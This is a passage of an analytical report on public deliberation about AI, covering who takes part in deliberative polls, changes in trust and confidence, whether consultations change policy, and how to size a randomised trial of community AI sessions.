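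These comparisons leave out income. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, sets out to examine income, age, sex and education using the 2023 forum. If rich and poor participants became more positive by different amounts, the overall rise would be a poor guide to how a session at a food bank would change participants' views.

The Norwegian researchers drew names from the national population registry and invited about 24,000 people, of whom fewer than one in 100 took part. Participants' average income was close to that of non-participants, and immigrants were only slightly underrepresented. But 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 36% of non-participants. The breakdown doesn't show whether any participants had been refugees or prisoners, although the poll was about decisions that affect both groups. Paying people more and not requiring them to reveal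 their views in public both make them more willing to accept such invitations, according to fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025), a summary of the wider research project.

The software may put some people off too. The Stanford platform uses an automated moderator that manages the queue of speakers and nudges quiet people to contribute. More than 90% of participants in the 2025 forum agreed that it gave everyone the opportunity to take part. But *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, and in which those who saw AI as risky were less willing to take part. A poll about AI that uses an AI moderator could therefore lose some of the people whose worries are most important to include.

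### Confidence, and what people do later

"Don't know" answers are a rough guide to confidence. The share of participants with no opinion on whether AI glasses should record things without the wearer's involvement fell from 13% before the discussion of the glasses to 4% afterwards. Participants became more willing to answer even though they had learned little about how AI works. This isn't necessarily a problem, because people can decide whether they mind being filmed by a stranger's glasses without understanding training data. It would be more worrying if the question were whether a particular model is safe.

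In the Harvard study, confidence instead meant how sure people were of their estimate of the risk. It rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall, and by 0.8 among people who had heard only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares think this supports the idea that people had really updated their beliefs, since those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But a persuasive speaker could produce the same pattern whether or not he was right. Neither study measured whether people felt more able to challenge an official or speak at a public meeting, the kind of confidence a benefits claimant needs.

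The most common action recorded after the polls is trying a chatbot. In the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who had ever used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71%. This increase is useful to Meta and may help some participants, but trying a chatbot is very different from challenging a decision. None of these polls counted appeals or complaints.

The best study of longer-term effects covers subjects other than AI. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed 523 American voters who had spent a long weekend in 2019 discussing issues such as immigration and healthcare. Their opinions had changed a great deal by the end of the weekend. Ten months later, their opinions had mostly moved back, and the remaining change was hard to distinguish from that in a control group.

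About a year after the event, however, participants' votes favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged with politics, and that this affected their votes even after the changes in their policy views had faded. This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to act, but it should also make organisers cautious, because the event had a large partisan effect that neither its organisers nor its participants had asked for, even though its materials were balanced.

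Some changes in opinion may last for months. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* reports that some changes persisted among more than 400 young Americans who deliberated in July 2024, including greater awareness of the trade-offs in using AI to moderate social media. The follow-up surveys took place around that November's election, so they don't show whether the changes lasted for years. The AI polls in Norway and for Meta compared answers only from before and just after the event.

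### Whether more trust is a success

Several organisations want engagement to make people trust AI. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in a deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. In Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, Fishkin described it as "building trust". Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops Report 2025*, a summary of meetings about AI policy, recommends AI literacy programmes partly to foster trust, which the guests considered critical to AI adoption.

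As with the Manchester roadshows, a rise in trust helps people only if the systems are trustworthy. The Dutch parents would not have been better off if a workshop in 2013 had persuaded them to trust the tax authority's risk model. But someone who refuses an accurate cancer test could be harmed by trusting too little.

Suppose participants read about two AI systems, one that has passed independent tests and one that nobody has tested, and rate their trust in each out of ten. Before a session, they give both 5. After one kind of session, they give both 7, so average trust has risen by two points, but they are no better at telling the systems apart. After another kind, they give the tested system 7 and the untested one 3. Average trust is still 5, so a survey about "AI" in general would show no effect, although these participants have learned something that could protect them.

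The Norwegian results look more like those from the first kind of session. Support for using AI rose by about the same amount for refugee placement, sick leave and parole, which suggests that people became more favourable to government AI in general. They still distinguished between uses, with parole remaining the least popular. At the British workshop on racial bias in policing, by contrast, every group that rated a tool for predicting reoffending rejected it, so the choice of participants and materials may matter as much as how much people learn.

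Engagement that makes people more afraid of AI, like engagement that makes them more enthusiastic, is better judged by whether they can give the strongest argument against the view they now hold. If success meant more concern about extinction, the talk at Harvard would count as a success for Soares, just as the polls would count as one for Meta if success meant more enthusiasm.

Opinion change should arguably be judged by how it came about instead of its direction. *DeliberationBench* (2026) takes this approach by using the changes in deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence their users. This makes sense if the materials are fair and the options are wide enough. But *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that these polls measure what a hypothetical, better-informed public would think about a limited set of options.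 In the forum on AI glasses, participants were given proposals about who should make the rules for using the glasses, but none of those proposals was to keep them off the market.

### Whether decisions change

Judith Townend interviewed eight civil servants and specialists in public participation in spring and summer 2026 to learn why public bodies ask for the public's views. Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026) presents the results, which concern justice and education. Townend first asked interviewees to complete a fictional story, so that they could describe problems without accusing their colleagues.

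Most interviewees described a culture in which officials were afraid to open their work to public and media scrutiny. They also said that engagement needs its own budget and support from senior staff. Some saw the government's enthusiasm for AI as a chance to make engagement more normal. The sample of eight is too small to show how common these attitudes are. All eight had worked on participation, so the sample also leaves out officials who think it is a waste of time. The interviews help explain why officials may avoid asking the public, but they don't measure how often officials act on the answers.

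In one case, public input from English schools probably changed the rules. In October 2025, the Department for Education and Connected by Data released a lesson plan with cards and worksheets about possible uses of AI in education. Classes debated statements from the department and other pupils, and recorded online whether they agreed. More than 1,000 pupils took part.

The Department for Education published new standards for AI products in schools on 19 January 2026. The standards, *Generative AI* (2026), now have sections on emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Davies says in *AI Funders Conference* that the pupils' views "directly influenced" the standards and strengthened the prohibitions on tools that manipulate pupils' emotions or pretend to be human. He adds that discussions about the relationship between pupils and teachers led some teachers to reconsider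 using AI to plan lessons or mark work.

Davies works for the organisation that ran the project, and the department had other reasons to act. It had also reviewed research and interviewed experts. Chantler-Hicks's *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress* reports that the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, referred to high-profile cases that had raised fears of a link between chatbots and self-harm. The pupils may have strengthened rules that the department would have written anyway. They also didn't get everything they wanted. Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) argues that a future update should give pupils and the government a stronger role in deciding whether a product is ready for schools.

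A department could make it easier to separate its own influence from the public's by publishing a draft before it consults anyone. Suppose pupils then make ten requests, and six of them appear in the final rules. If four of those were already in the draft, pupils could have caused two changes at most. If experts had separately asked for one of the two, pupils would be the only known source of just one change. Reporting that result would be more modest than saying pupils had shaped the rules, but more believable.

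The effects of other consultations are harder to find. In October 2025, the Stanford lab polled 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about that state's 2024 AI law. They discussed automated decisions about work, healthcare and housing, including the responsibilities of companies that make or use such software (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). In March 2026, a policy group that included the head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce unanimously backed changes to the law, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. It is unclear whether the group considered the poll. Unlike the people polled, the chamber could object to wording before the group reached agreement.

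Meta's response to the forum on AI agents is also hard to judge, because its report, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), lists what participants wanted, such as being able to approve an agent's final action, but doesn't name any product the company changed as a result.

A warning about a specific fault makes it easier to show that an organisation ignored someone. According to the ACLU, D.K. warned Intuit about its video interview platform a year before her own interview and never heard that the company had acted. If that is right, Intuit had the information it needed, and greater AI literacy for D.K. would have made no difference.

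### What a sound trial would need

Connected by Data recommends independent evaluations of public engagement to find out which methods work. For a session that community groups could run, the fairest test would be a randomised trial. Researchers could recruit lunch clubs, food banks and tenants' groups, and draw lots to decide which get a session on AI first. The others could have a session of the same length on another subject, such as energy bills, and get the AI session later. Like the Norwegian poll, this would separate the effect of learning about AI from the effect of attending a session.

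The number of people depends on the size of the effect that researchers want to detect. Suppose they are looking for 0.3 standard deviations, about half the effect that the Norwegian poll had on support for AI in parole decisions. An effect of this size would put the average participant above about 62% of the comparison group. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on a bell curve, and the number of people needed in each arm of the trial is:

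2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² = about 174

Allowing for a few unusable answers, that is about 180 people per arm. The formula assumes that everyone's answers are independent, but people in the same session hear the same facilitator and influence one another. Researchers measure how similar answers are within groups using the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer.

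If the correlation is 0.05 and each session has 15 people, the trial needs 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.7, times as many people, which is about 300 per arm, or 20 groups. With groups of eight, like those in Manchester, it would need only about 235 people per arm, but 30 groups. Putting 300 people in one hall might save money, but their answers would contain only about as much information as those of 19 independent people.

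Poor attendance would increase the number of people a trial needs. In the 2023 Meta forum, only 39% of the people invited to deliberate finished the process, compared with 74% of the control group. People who spend a weekend discussing AI may differ from those who don't, so comparing only the people who finished can be misleading. Researchers should compare everyone they assigned to each arm, including those who never came. But if only 40% attend, an effect of 0.3 on them becomes an average effect of 0.12 on the whole arm, and the trial needs more than six times as many people as it would with full attendance. Holding the session at a club's usual meeting, where most members would already be present, would avoid much of this problem.

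A trial also has to recruit the people it is meant to study. If half the participants are poor and half are not, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in the effect between the two groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of that size. A trial that recruited only people on low incomes would be cheaper and would test whether the session works for them, which is more useful to know.

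The researchers should choose their main measures beforehand and have someone other than the facilitator collect the answers. They could test knowledge by showing people an invented letter from a benefits office and asking what the claimant can do next, and test trust using descriptions of a good system and a bad one. Three months later, they could phone participants, since many may not use email, and ask whether they had challenged a decision, agreed a family password against voice-cloning fraud or contacted a councillor. They would need to record any change in officials' decisions separately, because 40 lunch clubs may all deal with the same council.

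Some organisations already reach enough people for a trial this large. The AI Safety Awareness Project has run more than 50 library workshops with about 20 people at each. With groups of that size, a trial would need 17 workshops per arm, or 34 in total. The project could have tested its workshops with its existing audience by drawing lots to decide which libraries went first and surveying library users at the others while they waited.
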